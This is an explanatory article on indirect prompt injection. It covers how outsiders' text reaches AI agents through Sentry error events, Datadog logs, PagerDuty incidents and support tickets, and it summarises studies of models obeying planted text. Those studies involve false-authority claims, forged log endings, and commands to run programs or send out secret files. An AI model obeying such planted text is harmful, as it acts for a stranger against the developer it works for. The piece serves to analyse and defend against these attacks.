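# Indirect prompt injection through error trackers, incident tools and ticketing systems

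## Error trackers, tickets and the agents that read them

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a language model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and words it so that the model acts for the attacker rather than its user. Error reports, logs, alerts and support tickets can now carry such text because software teams give them to AI agents, and people outside the company write parts of them. For example, when a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop, the error report it reads can include a shopper's typing mistake word for word.

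### What the records hold

Running software produces records about itself, which engineers call telemetry. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a security study of AI in IT operations by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, sorts telemetry into logs, metrics and traces. A log entry describes one event in text, such as a failed login. A metric is a measurement repeated over time, such as processor load or requests per second. A trace follows a single request from service to service, which helps an engineer find where it got stuck. Monitoring services such as Datadog collect telemetry, make it searchable and raise an alert when a measurement exceeds a set limit, such as the number of "page not found" errors within a few minutes.

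When a program fails, a small piece of code inside it sends the error tracker an error event, which is a report containing the error message, the stack trace (the chain of function calls that led to the failure) and details such as the browser version. Sentry, a widely used error tracker, groups repeated reports of the same failure into one "issue". It also stores logs, traces and replays of what a visitor did on the screen.

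Incident tools such as PagerDuty send each alert to the person on duty. Ticketing systems such as Jira and Zendesk record each request, fault or task as a ticket. On a support desk, a customer usually writes the first message in a ticket.

People used to read all the alerts, tickets and logs themselves. In the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko describes how an engineer responds to an alert by checking the playbook, collecting context, correlating it and fixing the fault. The next slide repeats these steps with robot icons added and a question mark after "Fix". Teams are turning to agents because there is more material to handle. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) observe that the layer of telemetry, tickets, dashboards and runbooks (written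 procedures for known faults) has grown faster than the teams that maintain it. Much of the context an engineer needs is in prose, in work orders and handover notes, which language models can process quickly.

### How an agent reads them

An agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a task. The model can only produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, and other software carries it out. The result, called the tool output, is added to the conversation for the model to read.

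A coding agent reads and changes code, and can usually run commands on a developer's machine. Anthropic gives an example using its own coding agent, Claude Code. The user asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model calls a tool that runs the tests, and the output lists three failures. It then calls for the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. The model then answers without calling a tool, which ends the loop. The user wrote one sentence, and every step after the first test run built on text that tools had returned.

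That text accumulates in the context window, which is all the text a model receives as input when it produces its next output. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and the tool calls and outputs so far. Its contents carry over from one action to the next, though in a long session the software may replace older parts with a summary. In Anthropic's API, an application returns a tool's output, labeled as a tool result, in a message with the user role.

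The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The standard was introduced in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The current specification is dated July 28, 2026.

An MCP server is the program that provides one such connection, for example to an error tracker. The application the user works in, which the standard calls the host, requests a list of the server's tools and passes the model's calls to the server. The official documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026) uses Sentry's server as an example, with the code editor Visual Studio Code as the host. A host can pool the tools of all its connected servers in one registry, so a model that reads error events through one connection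 may be able to edit files through another. The standard governs only the exchange, and each application's developers decide how it manages the text it gets back.

### Agents already on the job

Sentry hosts an MCP server that gives a customer's AI tools direct access to issues and errors. One request Sentry suggests to new users is to diagnose a particular issue and propose solutions. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, offers its own MCP server for Sentry and says it is meant for an agent to read an issue and its stack trace, diagnose the bug, then fix it in the codebase. Redpanda's tools can only read from Sentry, which is a sensible restriction, but the agent still needs another tool that can write to the codebase to make the fix.

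Sentry also sells its own agent, Seer. According to Sentry's *Autofix*, the guide to Seer's repair feature, the agent may examine error messages, stack traces, event metadata, logs, traces, performance data and the linked code. It looks for the root cause, plans a solution and writes the code change. It can also open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

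A developer can start Autofix manually. If automation is on, Sentry can also start it automatically once an issue has at least 10 events, has occurred within the last 14 days and gets a high enough fixability score from a model. The customer chooses where Autofix stops, from the diagnosis through to a drafted pull request. Seer can hand the code-writing step to Claude, Cursor or GitHub Copilot agents. Claude receives the diagnosis and the plan as a prompt, so a conclusion that Seer drew from an error event can reach Claude as an instruction.

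Operations agents diagnose faults in running systems and propose or carry out repairs. In July, PagerDuty (2026) described how its SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent does the initial investigation of an incident. The agent checks whether the monitor has recovered, pulls the relevant traces, summarises the patterns in them and may look for recent code changes. It then gives the person on duty a diagnosis and a ranked list of next steps. In PagerDuty's example, a measure of tool selection by one of its own chat assistants had fallen below a threshold. The agent diagnosed a real but minor decline and recommended closing the incident with some follow-up work.

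Pasquini and colleagues describe a cycle common to such products. An alert from a monitoring rule, a ticketing system or a chat message activates the agent, which then queries telemetry over several rounds. Once the agent settles on a cause, it submits a solution, either to a person who carries it out or to another agent that can run commands on the affected machine.

Vendor pages describe what a product can do, but not how many customers have turned on the automatic settings. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but substantially less complete evidence for agents that change running systems.

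### A typing mistake, followed to the model

An invented example shows how an outsider's words travel through this machinery when nobody means any harm.

1. A customer of an online shop types "two dozen" into the box for the quantity.
2. The shop's code tries to turn the text into a whole number and fails. It raises an exception, the signal by which a program reports that it cannot carry on. In the programming language Python, the standard message for this failure quotes the text that caused it, so the error message now contains the words "two dozen".
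3. The error tracker's code inside the shop sends off an error event with the message, the stack trace and some details of the request. The tracker stores it.
4. The next morning a developer asks a coding agent to find out why the checkout keeps failing, and to fix it.
5. The model calls the tool that fetches the issue. The tracker's MCP server returns the error event, and the host adds it to the conversation as tool output. This is the step at which the customer's words enter the model's context window.
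6. The model calls for the relevant source file, adds a check that asks the customer for digits, runs the tests and reports that the checkout works.

Everything here worked as it should. The customer's phrase was even the best clue in the report, since the stack trace alone would have shown where the code failed but not which input made it fail. Yet nobody at the shop decided to let strangers write to the developer's agent. The code copied a value into a message, as such code routinely does, the tracker stored what it received, and the developer may never have opened the event.

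The phrase could not act as an instruction before the fifth step. The shop's code treated it as a bad quantity, and the tracker stored it as a string of characters. In the context window, it sits alongside the developer's request, which is also written in English.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Suppose the next visitor types into the same box a sentence addressed to whoever comes to repair the error. The code fails again, the tracker stores the event, and the sentence reaches the model's context window by the same route. Whether the model acts on it depends on the model and the software around it.

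In a prompt injection, someone who controls part of a model's input tries to replace the model's intended task with another. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user, who may be trying to get round a chatbot's content rules or extract its hidden instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which the prompt comes from someone other than the user. The attacker puts text where an application is likely to fetch it, and the application passes it to the model. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application feeds retrieved material to a model. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. Those systems are a poor guide to how often an agent of 2026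 would comply, but the attack route is the same.

Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive delivery, in which the attacker leaves text on a public page for a search to find, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends the text, for example by email. Error events and tickets are forms of active delivery. An outsider can send them, the receiving system is built to accept them (Sentry and Datadog accept events sent with write keys that are often public), and a reported failure gives someone a reason to look.

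Companies control who may instruct their agents when they recognise something as an instruction. According to Sentry, a person needs write access to the code repository to have Seer revise a pull request by commenting on GitHub. A shopper who triggers an error event doesn't need that access, but Seer reads the event too. Sentry reasonably treats the comment as an instruction and the event as evidence, but the model receives both as text and could mistake part of the event for an instruction.

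### The older flaw of log injection

Security engineers knew long before language models that outsiders could tamper with records through their input. Log injection, as Pasquini and colleagues define it, occurs when a system writes untrusted input into a log without properly cleaning or encoding it. Many logs are plain files with one event per line. If an application copies a user name containing a line break into such a file, the text after the break starts a new line and looks like an entry from the application. An attacker can use forged entries to hide other activity or mislead investigators. The usual remedy is to encode line breaks and other control characters so that the input stays inside its own entry.

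That remedy does not stop the sentence in the quantity box. Pasquini and colleagues use logs to carry text to an operations agent, and they stress that their method does not depend on breaking the log's format or confusing the software that parses it. They call it telemetry injection because it also works through traces and metrics. The entry that contains "two dozen" is well formed, with one event, the right fields and every quotation mark closed. An entry with a sentence in the same place would also pass a format check, because the danger lies in how the model interprets the sentence.

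## Which fields outsiders can write, and how the text reaches an agent

An attacker-writable field is any part of a record whose content someone outside the organisation can choose or influence. In the online shop's error event, the words "two dozen" are in such a field. The shop's developers chose the name of the function that failed, but someone who forges a whole event can make up function names too.

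Outsiders' text gets into records through four kinds of fields. Some are open to anyone by design, some echo part of a request, some hold text that a person submitted on purpose, and some hold text copied from another system. One record can contain all four.

### Fields open to anyone by design

A DSN (Data Source Name) is the identifier that lets an application send events to a Sentry project. It contains a server address, a public key and a project number. According to Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)*, customers can safely leave it public because it only lets people submit events and related data, not read anything. Any user can send a company events "with any information they want", according to the same page, which describes such abuse as rare.

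A web page's code runs on the visitor's computer, so the page has to contain the DSN to report failures there to Sentry. In the thread *DSN private/public* on Sentry's forum, someone replying for the company explained that nobody can hide a DSN in browser code, so Sentry doesn't tell customers that it is a secret. A customer objected that some DSNs could be kept private and that this was worth some effort.

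The customer had a point, because a program that runs only on the company's own servers doesn't need to expose its DSN. Sentry recommends separate projects, each with its own DSN, for a website's front end and its server. An outsider with the browser's DSN can then add forged events only to the front-end project, but if the company uses one DSN for both, forged events can appear among the server's real failures.

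The policy also made sense when only people read the events. In another forum reply, Sentry said it hadn't heard of misused DSNs causing problems in practice, and that real crash reports nobody cared about were a much bigger nuisance. A forged event could waste an engineer's time. Now the same event can reach an agent that has permission to read files and run commands, so permission to write events has become more valuable to an attacker. The Next Web reported in *Agentjacking* that the security company Tenet Security used a fake error event to make coding agents run its code.

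A company can block the addresses that forged events come from, or replace the DSN. Replacing it doesn't help for long on a public website, because the page must include the new one too. Installed copies of a phone app keep using the old DSN, so revoking it stops their genuine reports. Sentry recommends building apps so that they can receive a new DSN without an update, but acknowledges that this isn't always practical.

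Datadog separates its public and secret credentials more sharply. According to Datadog's *API and Application Keys*, the program that collects data on a company's machines needs an API key to submit metrics and events. (Datadog calls this program the Datadog Agent, but it contains no language model.) Browser, mobile and TV apps would expose an API key, so they use a client token instead. With a client token, an app can submit logs and events for Real User Monitoring, the Datadog product that records how visitors experience an application.

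Datadog says the client token is unencrypted and visible on the user's side, but sees no risk of data loss because the token can only send data. Someone who misuses it can still choose what to send, and browser logs can include error messages and custom attributes, which are extra named fields that developers define. An outsider would need the secret API key to pose as the collector and submit false readings of processor load.

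### Fields that echo a request

An outsider doesn't need a key when the company's own software logs what they send. For example, a web server commonly logs the URL a visitor requested and the user agent, a line of text that is meant to identify the browser but that the sender can set to anything.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied security log fields that outsiders can write. Their attacker has no credentials or internal network access and can only send traffic to public services. Pandey and Bhujang list user agents, web addresses, request bodies, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames as fields this attacker can fill. The system logs all traffic anyway, so the attacker needs no further step to deliver the text. Pandey and Bhujang generated their logs from templates, and they caution that real logging systems shorten and reformat text in ways that could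 help or hinder an attacker.

Fields differ in how much text they can hold. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company notes that the web standard he consulted sets no maximum length for a user agent. He expected less room in Windows, whose documentation limited usernames to 20 characters, but when he tried to log in with a 30-character name, the record of the failed attempt contained all of it. He then put 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain field, and Windows recorded all 240, enough for two or three sentences. Microsoft told him the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

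Windows refused all of those logins. The access control worked, and the refusal was the event that put the text in the log.

According to Sentry's *Request Interface*, an error event can hold a request's web address, its query string (the part of the address that carries search terms and similar values) and the data a visitor submitted. Sentry tells developers to trim the submitted data and says its reporting code should discard large bodies by default, but a short sentence would survive both measures. An exception's message can also quote the input, as the shop's did.

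Cloud providers also log the calls that customers and their programs make. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) uses CloudTrail, Amazon's record of activity in a customer's cloud account. It describes such logs as partly written by the adversary because the provider records some client-supplied values word for word, including user agents, request parameters and object keys (the names of stored files). Its design therefore groups related events using only values that come from the provider. The attacker already has working credentials, perhaps stolen from a developer, so writing to these logs requires more access than in Pandey and Bhujang's scenario.

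### Fields that people fill in on purpose

A service desk exists to receive text from people outside the team that reads it, usually through a form or by email. Some companies require an account, while others accept mail from any address. Either way, the sender can write whole paragraphs and often attach files.

Injected text is easier to disguise in a ticket than in a user agent. A sentence addressed to an engineer looks odd in a line that normally names a browser, and a person or filter might notice it. Tickets are supposed to contain requests in ordinary language, such as "please send me a copy of my invoice". An attacker's request can have the same form, so whoever handles it has to consider whether the sender is entitled to it. Researchers have used such requests against agents connected to Jira.

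### Fields copied from another system

Incident tools and ticketing systems create many of their records automatically. PagerDuty turns alerts from monitoring services into incidents, and ticketing systems turn emails sent to a support address into tickets. If the alert or email contains text written by an outsider, the incident or ticket can contain it too.

The outsider needs no credential for the receiving system because the integration between the two systems has one. Suppose a company sets up an alert for failed payments and includes the latest error message in the alert's text. A shopper's input can then pass from the error message to the alert, then to the incident, and then to a follow-up ticket. The ticketing system may show the integration as the author, without indicating that a shopper supplied part of the text.

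The way these incidents are built suggests that PagerDuty is exposed, but this is an inference, not the finding of a published attack. Traces are another possible source of outsiders' text. In the company's own example of the faltering chat assistant, PagerDuty's SRE Agent pulls traces that record each interaction in full, including the model calls, tool calls and outputs. If the public can use a chatbot monitored in this way, its traces can contain messages from strangers, which the agent reads while working out what went wrong.

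### The products compared

Sentry and Datadog document how data enters their systems and what their MCP servers offer an agent. Glama's *get_error_details*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, describes a tool in Sentry's server that returns an issue's error message and stack trace. The tools listed in Anthropic's *Sentry*, the page for adding Sentry to Claude, include one for issue details and another for files attached to an event. Datadog's default tools cover logs, metrics, traces, monitors, incidents, events and other records.

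The Jira and Zendesk rows in the table below, and the open fields listed for PagerDuty, are inferences from how service desks generally work.

| Product | Fields outsiders can write | Credential needed to write them | What an agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Any part of a forged event; request data and quoted input in a genuine one | A DSN, often public, for a forged event; none for echoed input | Error message, stack trace, issue details, attachments and Seer's analysis, through Sentry's MCP server |
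| Datadog | Browser and mobile logs, custom attributes, user agents, form responses | A client token, visible to users, for logs sent directly; none for echoed input | Logs, metrics, traces, monitors, incidents and events, through Datadog's MCP server |
| PagerDuty | Outsiders' words copied into an alert; messages in a public chatbot's traces | None of the outsider's own, since another system does the copying | Monitor status, traces and code, which the built-in SRE Agent reads to produce a diagnosis |
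| Jira | Title, description, comments and attachments of a service-desk request | An account or an email address, depending on the company's settings | The ticket's text, if the connection gives access to it |
| Zendesk | Subject, messages and attachments of a support request | Often only an email address | The ticket's conversation, if the connection gives access to it |
| Cloud logs (CloudTrail) | Object names, request parameters, user agents | Working cloud credentials, in Manivannan and Alharthi's scenario | Log records, which their prototype agent fetches through MCP tools |

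Reading events requires much stricter credentials than writing them. To connect an agent to Sentry's server, an employee logs in and approves the requested permissions. Redpanda's own server for Sentry goes further by running every call under the name of the employee who made it, rather than through a shared account. Both arrangements control who may read an event, but they don't establish who wrote it.

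Datadog warns in the documentation for its MCP server that some results contain content that users or monitored systems can set, and that an agent might interpret as instructions. Its examples are tags, form responses, database queries, the commands that started a program, and labels on Docker containers (packaged pieces of software). A stranger can fill in a form, but would usually need access to the customer's systems to set a container's label. Datadog adds that its server returns this content as data without running it, and that Datadog cannot control how the customer's agent interprets it.

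### Fetched, pushed or passed on

The most direct route begins with a user's request, as in the shop example. That developer had a particular failure in mind, but requests are often broader. Sentry suggests that new users ask for all the unresolved crashes in an app, or for the errors in one source file along with proposed solutions. A search like that returns whatever matches, so the agent can read a forged event that the developer doesn't know about.

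Datadog says its MCP server receives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a search query, but not the user's prompt or the model's reasoning. The server therefore cannot compare the text it returns with what the user asked for.

An alert can also send a record to an agent before anyone asks a question. Datadog's *Investigate Issues* describes Bits Investigation, an agent that automatically looks into alerts and provides a root cause analysis. If automatic investigation is on, the agent starts when a monitor enters the alert state, but not for warnings or test notifications. It can work from monitors that watch logs as well as numbers.

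This kind of automation helps an attacker with timing. On the fetched route, injected text sits in the tracker until somebody looks at the right issue, which may never happen. An alert brings the agent to the records soon after the fault, when the attacker's entries are likely to be among the most recent. An attacker can also cause the fault deliberately to trigger the alert.

Finally, an agent can receive the text through another AI's summary, as Claude does when Seer hands it a diagnosis and a plan. A coding agent can also request Seer's analysis through Sentry's MCP server and then collect the recommended fix. Other products pass their conclusions on through shared tools, where another agent may read them later. PagerDuty wants its SRE Agent to file follow-up tickets for the team that owns a faulty AI feature. Adversa AI's *Datadog Bits AI Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's rating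 based largely on Datadog's documentation, lists Slack messages, Jira tickets and GitHub pull requests among the places where Datadog's agents send their output.

Pandey and Bhujang found that summarising doesn't dependably filter out injected text, even though the first model rewrites the material in its own words and can leave out a stray sentence. They had GPT-4o mini summarise log entries that recorded attacks, after adding text that imitated the end of the log and a verdict that all was well. With no defences in place, 96% of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or otherwise went along with the added text. When the model had to choose among prepared summaries, the figure was 38%. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, and no second agent read the summaries in the experiment.

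A summary may also omit the injected sentence but retain its effect. In the LevelBlue tests, text in a log instructed the model to report a false network address and not mention the change. The model's summaries presented the false address as fact. If an agent received only such a summary, neither it nor an injection classifier (a filter that tries to recognise injected text) would have any suspicious wording to detect.

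### Borderline cases

The definition covers text that outsiders "choose or influence", which can include text in fields that only staff can edit. In Datadog, for example, engineers can write troubleshooting steps in a monitor's message or link to a page that contains them, and Datadog's *Knowledge Sources* describes how its agent uses those steps as a runbook. Customers have no access to the message, but an engineer might paste in a customer's complaint to help colleagues recognise the symptom. The customer chose those words, so that passage is attacker-writable even though the field's permissions are correct.

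This would be an unreliable way to attack a company, since it depends on an employee copying the right passage. If the passage does get copied into a runbook, it is unusually well placed for the attacker, because the agent consults runbooks for directions rather than for evidence, as it does with logs.

Numeric metrics are another borderline case. Anyone can raise the count of failed logins by failing to log in, so outsiders influence the number and the definition includes it. A number cannot carry injected text, but it can mislead an agent about the state of the system, just as it could mislead a person. The labels attached to a metric need separate attention because they are text. If developers tag a count of searches with each visitor's search term, the visitor has written a label that is sent with the number.

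A ticket from a trusted colleague can also contain text written by outsiders. Suppose an engineer named Priya reports that logins are failing, asks for someone to restart the login service, and pastes 20 lines of log underneath. Priya is entitled to give that instruction, but the attempted usernames in the log came from whoever tried to log in. A rule that trusts or distrusts whole tickets according to their author will therefore be wrong about either the request or the usernames.

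Pasting also removes the log's field labels, which software could have used to separate values that outsiders supplied, such as usernames, from those the system recorded. The description in Priya's ticket is a single block of text, so an agent that fetches it receives the usernames and the request to restart the service together.

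## Why a model acts on text it was only asked to read

Suppose the online shop's error event contains a stranger's sentence recommending that whoever repairs the checkout run a certain program first. The tracker stores the sentence and the host passes it along, but nothing happens unless the model turns it into a tool call. The argument that a model may do so has four steps:

1. The user's request and the tool output reach the model as one sequence of text.
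2. Markers label the parts of that sequence by origin, but the model respects the labels only as far as its training has taught it to.
3. A request such as "fix this error" invites the model to act on what the report says.
4. Whoever writes part of the report can therefore supply the action.

Developers have put a lot of work into training models to respect the labels, and current models refuse many planted commands. A user's request that invites the agent to act on an error report is harder to deal with, because an agent that took no direction from the report could not repair much.

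### One sequence of tokens

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The whole context window, including tool output, is one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model does not inherently distinguish between data and instructions.

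His title refers to SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a shop builds a query by pasting a customer's name into a command, a customer who enters SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the name separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as part of the command.

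A model has no such separate slot for data, and it is hard to see how it could have one and still do the same work. The agent in the shop example found the bug because the model could interpret "two dozen" as English. A model that couldn't interpret the contents of an error message couldn't be misled by them, but it would also be poor at debugging.

The software tracks where each piece of text came from and passes this information to the model through role markers, special tokens that divide the sequence into system, user and tool text. An outsider typing into a web form normally can't produce a genuine marker, so the model does receive information about where the shopper's words came from. But a marker is just one more input to the model's prediction, and it doesn't block a tool call the way a database engine prevents a name from being run as a command.

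### How far training makes a model respect the markers

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more trusted source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user and tool. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and also puts tool output at the bottom.

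These levels are coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels because developers fix the role labels during training. One tool label covers a whole error event, so it doesn't distinguish the stack trace from the phrase a customer typed.

Training makes a difference. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini by rewarding it for obeying the more trusted instruction, while another model kept generating new attacks to make it disobey. GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% on a public benchmark, CyberSecEval 2.

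They then paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, where they averaged 52 attempts per task. A model can therefore score perfectly on a fixed set of attacks and still fail regularly against persistent people. The tasks were simple ones, such as keeping a PIN secret, so 11.7% is not an estimate for agents that read error reports. An outsider writing to an error tracker also usually can't see the model's responses, which makes it harder to improve an attack.

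In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for such failures. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to identify which marker surrounded each token. Because the words were the same every time, the probe could learn only the effects of the markers.

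Researchers changed the markers on real user messages to label them as tool output, then used a probe to test how four open models represented the text. On average, the probe assigned a probability of 76% to 88% to user text and no more than 20% to tool output. If the markers determined how the models represented the text, the probe should have identified it as tool output. These models represent text that sounds like a user much as they represent text from a user.

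Ye and colleagues also linked the probe's ratings to behaviour. They wrote 212 framings for one command telling an agent to send away a secret file, and hid them in web pages the agent was summarising. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated it least like user text and 70% when rated most like user text. The relationship held after they accounted for the role each framing claimed, but a framing can also persuade a model in ways the probe doesn't measure, so this doesn't fully establish the cause. The probed models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish roles better.

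Some models already resist crude injection attempts. In one test, a fake user command in a web page succeeded at most 2% of the time against five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, but 26% of the time against a sixth, the small open model gpt-oss-20b.

A model can also recognise a conflict between instructions and still follow the wrong one. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, a system instruction to answer only in English, and later had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when there was one harmless exchange in between, and never when there were eight. Yet when asked directly whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right. This conflict was between the system and the user, so it is only an analogy for tool output, but an agent working on a difficult bug also accumulates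 a lot of text after its original instructions.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, left the prompt unchanged and altered the values a model had computed from it, strengthening the trusted parts and weakening the conflicting ones. On tests built around such conflicts, this raised compliance with the trusted instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%. The same words, with the same markers, can therefore produce very different behaviour depending on how much weight the model gives each part.

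Developers can put tags around outside text and tell the model to treat everything inside them as data. David C, citing research by Microsoft, says this makes injection harder. But the tags are also text in the sequence, so they work only if the model follows that instruction.

### What "fix this error" authorises

The user's request can change whether a piece of tool output counts as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email from an outsider asking when a company will release its next product. The question is something to report if the user asks for a summary of new emails, but something to act on if the user asks the agent to respond to them. Similarly, "list this week's errors" asks for information from error reports, while "fix this error" asks the agent to act on what a report says.

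The instruction hierarchy settles conflicts, but the stranger's sentence need not conflict with anything. Guo and colleagues state the rule in terms of sets. Let B be the set of responses that are still acceptable, beginning with every possible response, and let C be the set that would satisfy the instructions from one role. Going through the roles from most to least trusted, the model should update B like this:

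Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

An instruction from a less trusted role thus limits which responses the model may choose, unless no response could satisfy both it and the more trusted instructions. In the shop example, the developer's request allows any response that repairs the checkout. The stranger's sentence asks the model to run a certain program first. Some responses do both, so on a literal reading the model should run the program.

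The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives tool messages "No Authority". Under the spec, a model should ignore instructions in these messages unless a more trusted instruction delegates authority to them. Kariyappa and Suh instead count any action outside the scope the user authorised as a conflict, even if nobody explicitly prohibited it.

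Both approaches work well when the planted action is clearly out of place, such as uploading a password file while fixing a quantity box. They work less well when the action is routine, because developers often install missing packages, clear caches or run diagnostic scripts, and genuine error messages often recommend these steps. The model has to judge whether the step is part of the repair, and some of its evidence is text the attacker wrote.

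It is also unclear how much authority a user delegates by asking a model to "fix this error". OpenAI discusses a user who asks the assistant to follow security instructions on an internal wiki page that an attacker has altered. The assistant should notice that the page tells it to disable two-factor authentication, point this out and ask for confirmation. In that example, the user has explicitly delegated authority to the page, and the attacker's instruction is easy to spot. A developer who asks for a fix hasn't said how far to trust the error report, and a malicious instruction in it may look like ordinary maintenance.

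A narrower request gives the attacker less room. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI advises users to give explicit instructions rather than ask an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed. Similarly, "make the quantity box reject words" is safer than "fix this error". But a developer who can write the narrower request has already done much of the diagnosis the agent was supposed to do.

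### Command injection, jailbreaking and tool poisoning

Three other attacks resemble this one, but the defences against them don't carry over.

In command injection, such as SQL injection, ordinary software passes an outsider's text to an interpreter that runs it as code. The interpreter follows fixed rules of syntax, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade anything. Injected text for an agent can be plain English with no code in it. The model then writes a valid command itself, and the tool runs it for an agent that has permission, so a check for malformed input finds nothing wrong. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that this flaw can be fully fixed in a language model.

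In jailbreaking, the user tries to get a model to break its rules. In prompt injection, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains, a third party misleads the model. The developer who asked for a fix is a victim. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may help if the planted command is obviously harmful, but a request to install a package is usually acceptable, and it is a problem here because it came from the third party instead of the developer.

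**Tool poisoning** puts the hostile text in a tool's description or settings, which a model reads to decide how to use the tool. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven applications that connect to MCP servers and found large differences between them. For example, Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible. The attack requires someone to connect a malicious server or an attacker to tamper with a trusted one. In the shop example, the tracker's server is genuine and its descriptions contain no hostile text, so a company could vet every server it connects and still receive the stranger's sentence in an error event.

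### Borrowed authority and borrowed format

If a model judges text partly by how it sounds, an attacker can benefit from imitating sources the model trusts. In authority mimicry, the attacker poses as someone entitled to give orders, such as the user or a security manager. In format mimicry, the attacker copies the structure of trusted material, for example by faking the end of a log and adding what looks like an official conclusion. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple attempts to override the model's instructions.

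Ye and colleagues found that simply attributing a command to the user helps it pass as user text. Of their 212 framings, 24% did this, including all of the 5% that the probe rated most like user text.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang compared both kinds of mimicry with cruder attacks. They used GPT-4o mini as a security analyst and gave it 200 synthetic logs in each condition: 120 that recorded an attack, such as SQL injection or an attempt to log in with stolen passwords, and 80 that were harmless. In each malicious log, they injected text into one field that an outsider could write to.

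One experiment used four types of injected text: direct commands to disregard the model's instructions, false claims to be from security staff, forged structure that imitated the end of the log and a verdict, and text disguised with a prefix that made it look encoded. The model's three tasks were labelling each event, summarising it and recommending a response.

The experiment also used four levels of defence. The weakest was an ordinary prompt with no protection. The next put tags around every field and warned the model that the values were untrusted. The other two kept the tags and warning, and added either a filter that removed suspicious wording or a rule that the answer had to be a set label or a prepared sentence. Combining the four attacks, four defences and three tasks gave 48 conditions.

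The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the malicious logs, first with no defence and then with restricted output, which had the lowest average success rate. An attack counted as successful if the model labelled the event benign, recommended no action, discouraged escalation, or wrote a summary that went along with the injected text or left out the attack.

| Injected text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
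|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Forged structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised as encoded | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct overrides never got a malicious log labelled benign, under any defence. Pandey and Bhujang attribute this to safety training against a well-known phrase. False authority attacks appeared in the same fields and gave the model no better reason to obey, yet they succeeded on 68% of logs with no defence in place. If the model had been discounting text because of where it came from, both attacks should have failed. It seems instead to have rejected direct overrides because it recognised their wording.

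Tags and a warning reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks in labelling from 68% to 15%, but left forged-structure attacks at 17%. In summaries, forged-structure attacks still succeeded 75% of the time. Restricting the output to set labels, with the tags still in place, raised the success rate of false-authority attacks from 15% to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang point out that the restriction applies only after the model has read the claim. That explains why the restriction might not help, but it isn't a very convincing explanation of why it would make things worse.

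Across all tasks and attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with restricted output. These averages overstate how well the defences would work against an attacker who can choose the method, because they include the disguised text, which always failed. An attacker who knew that the model was writing summaries would choose forged structure and succeed 38% of the time against restricted output. The disguised text was ordinary words after a misleading prefix, so its failure is weak evidence about text that is actually encoded.

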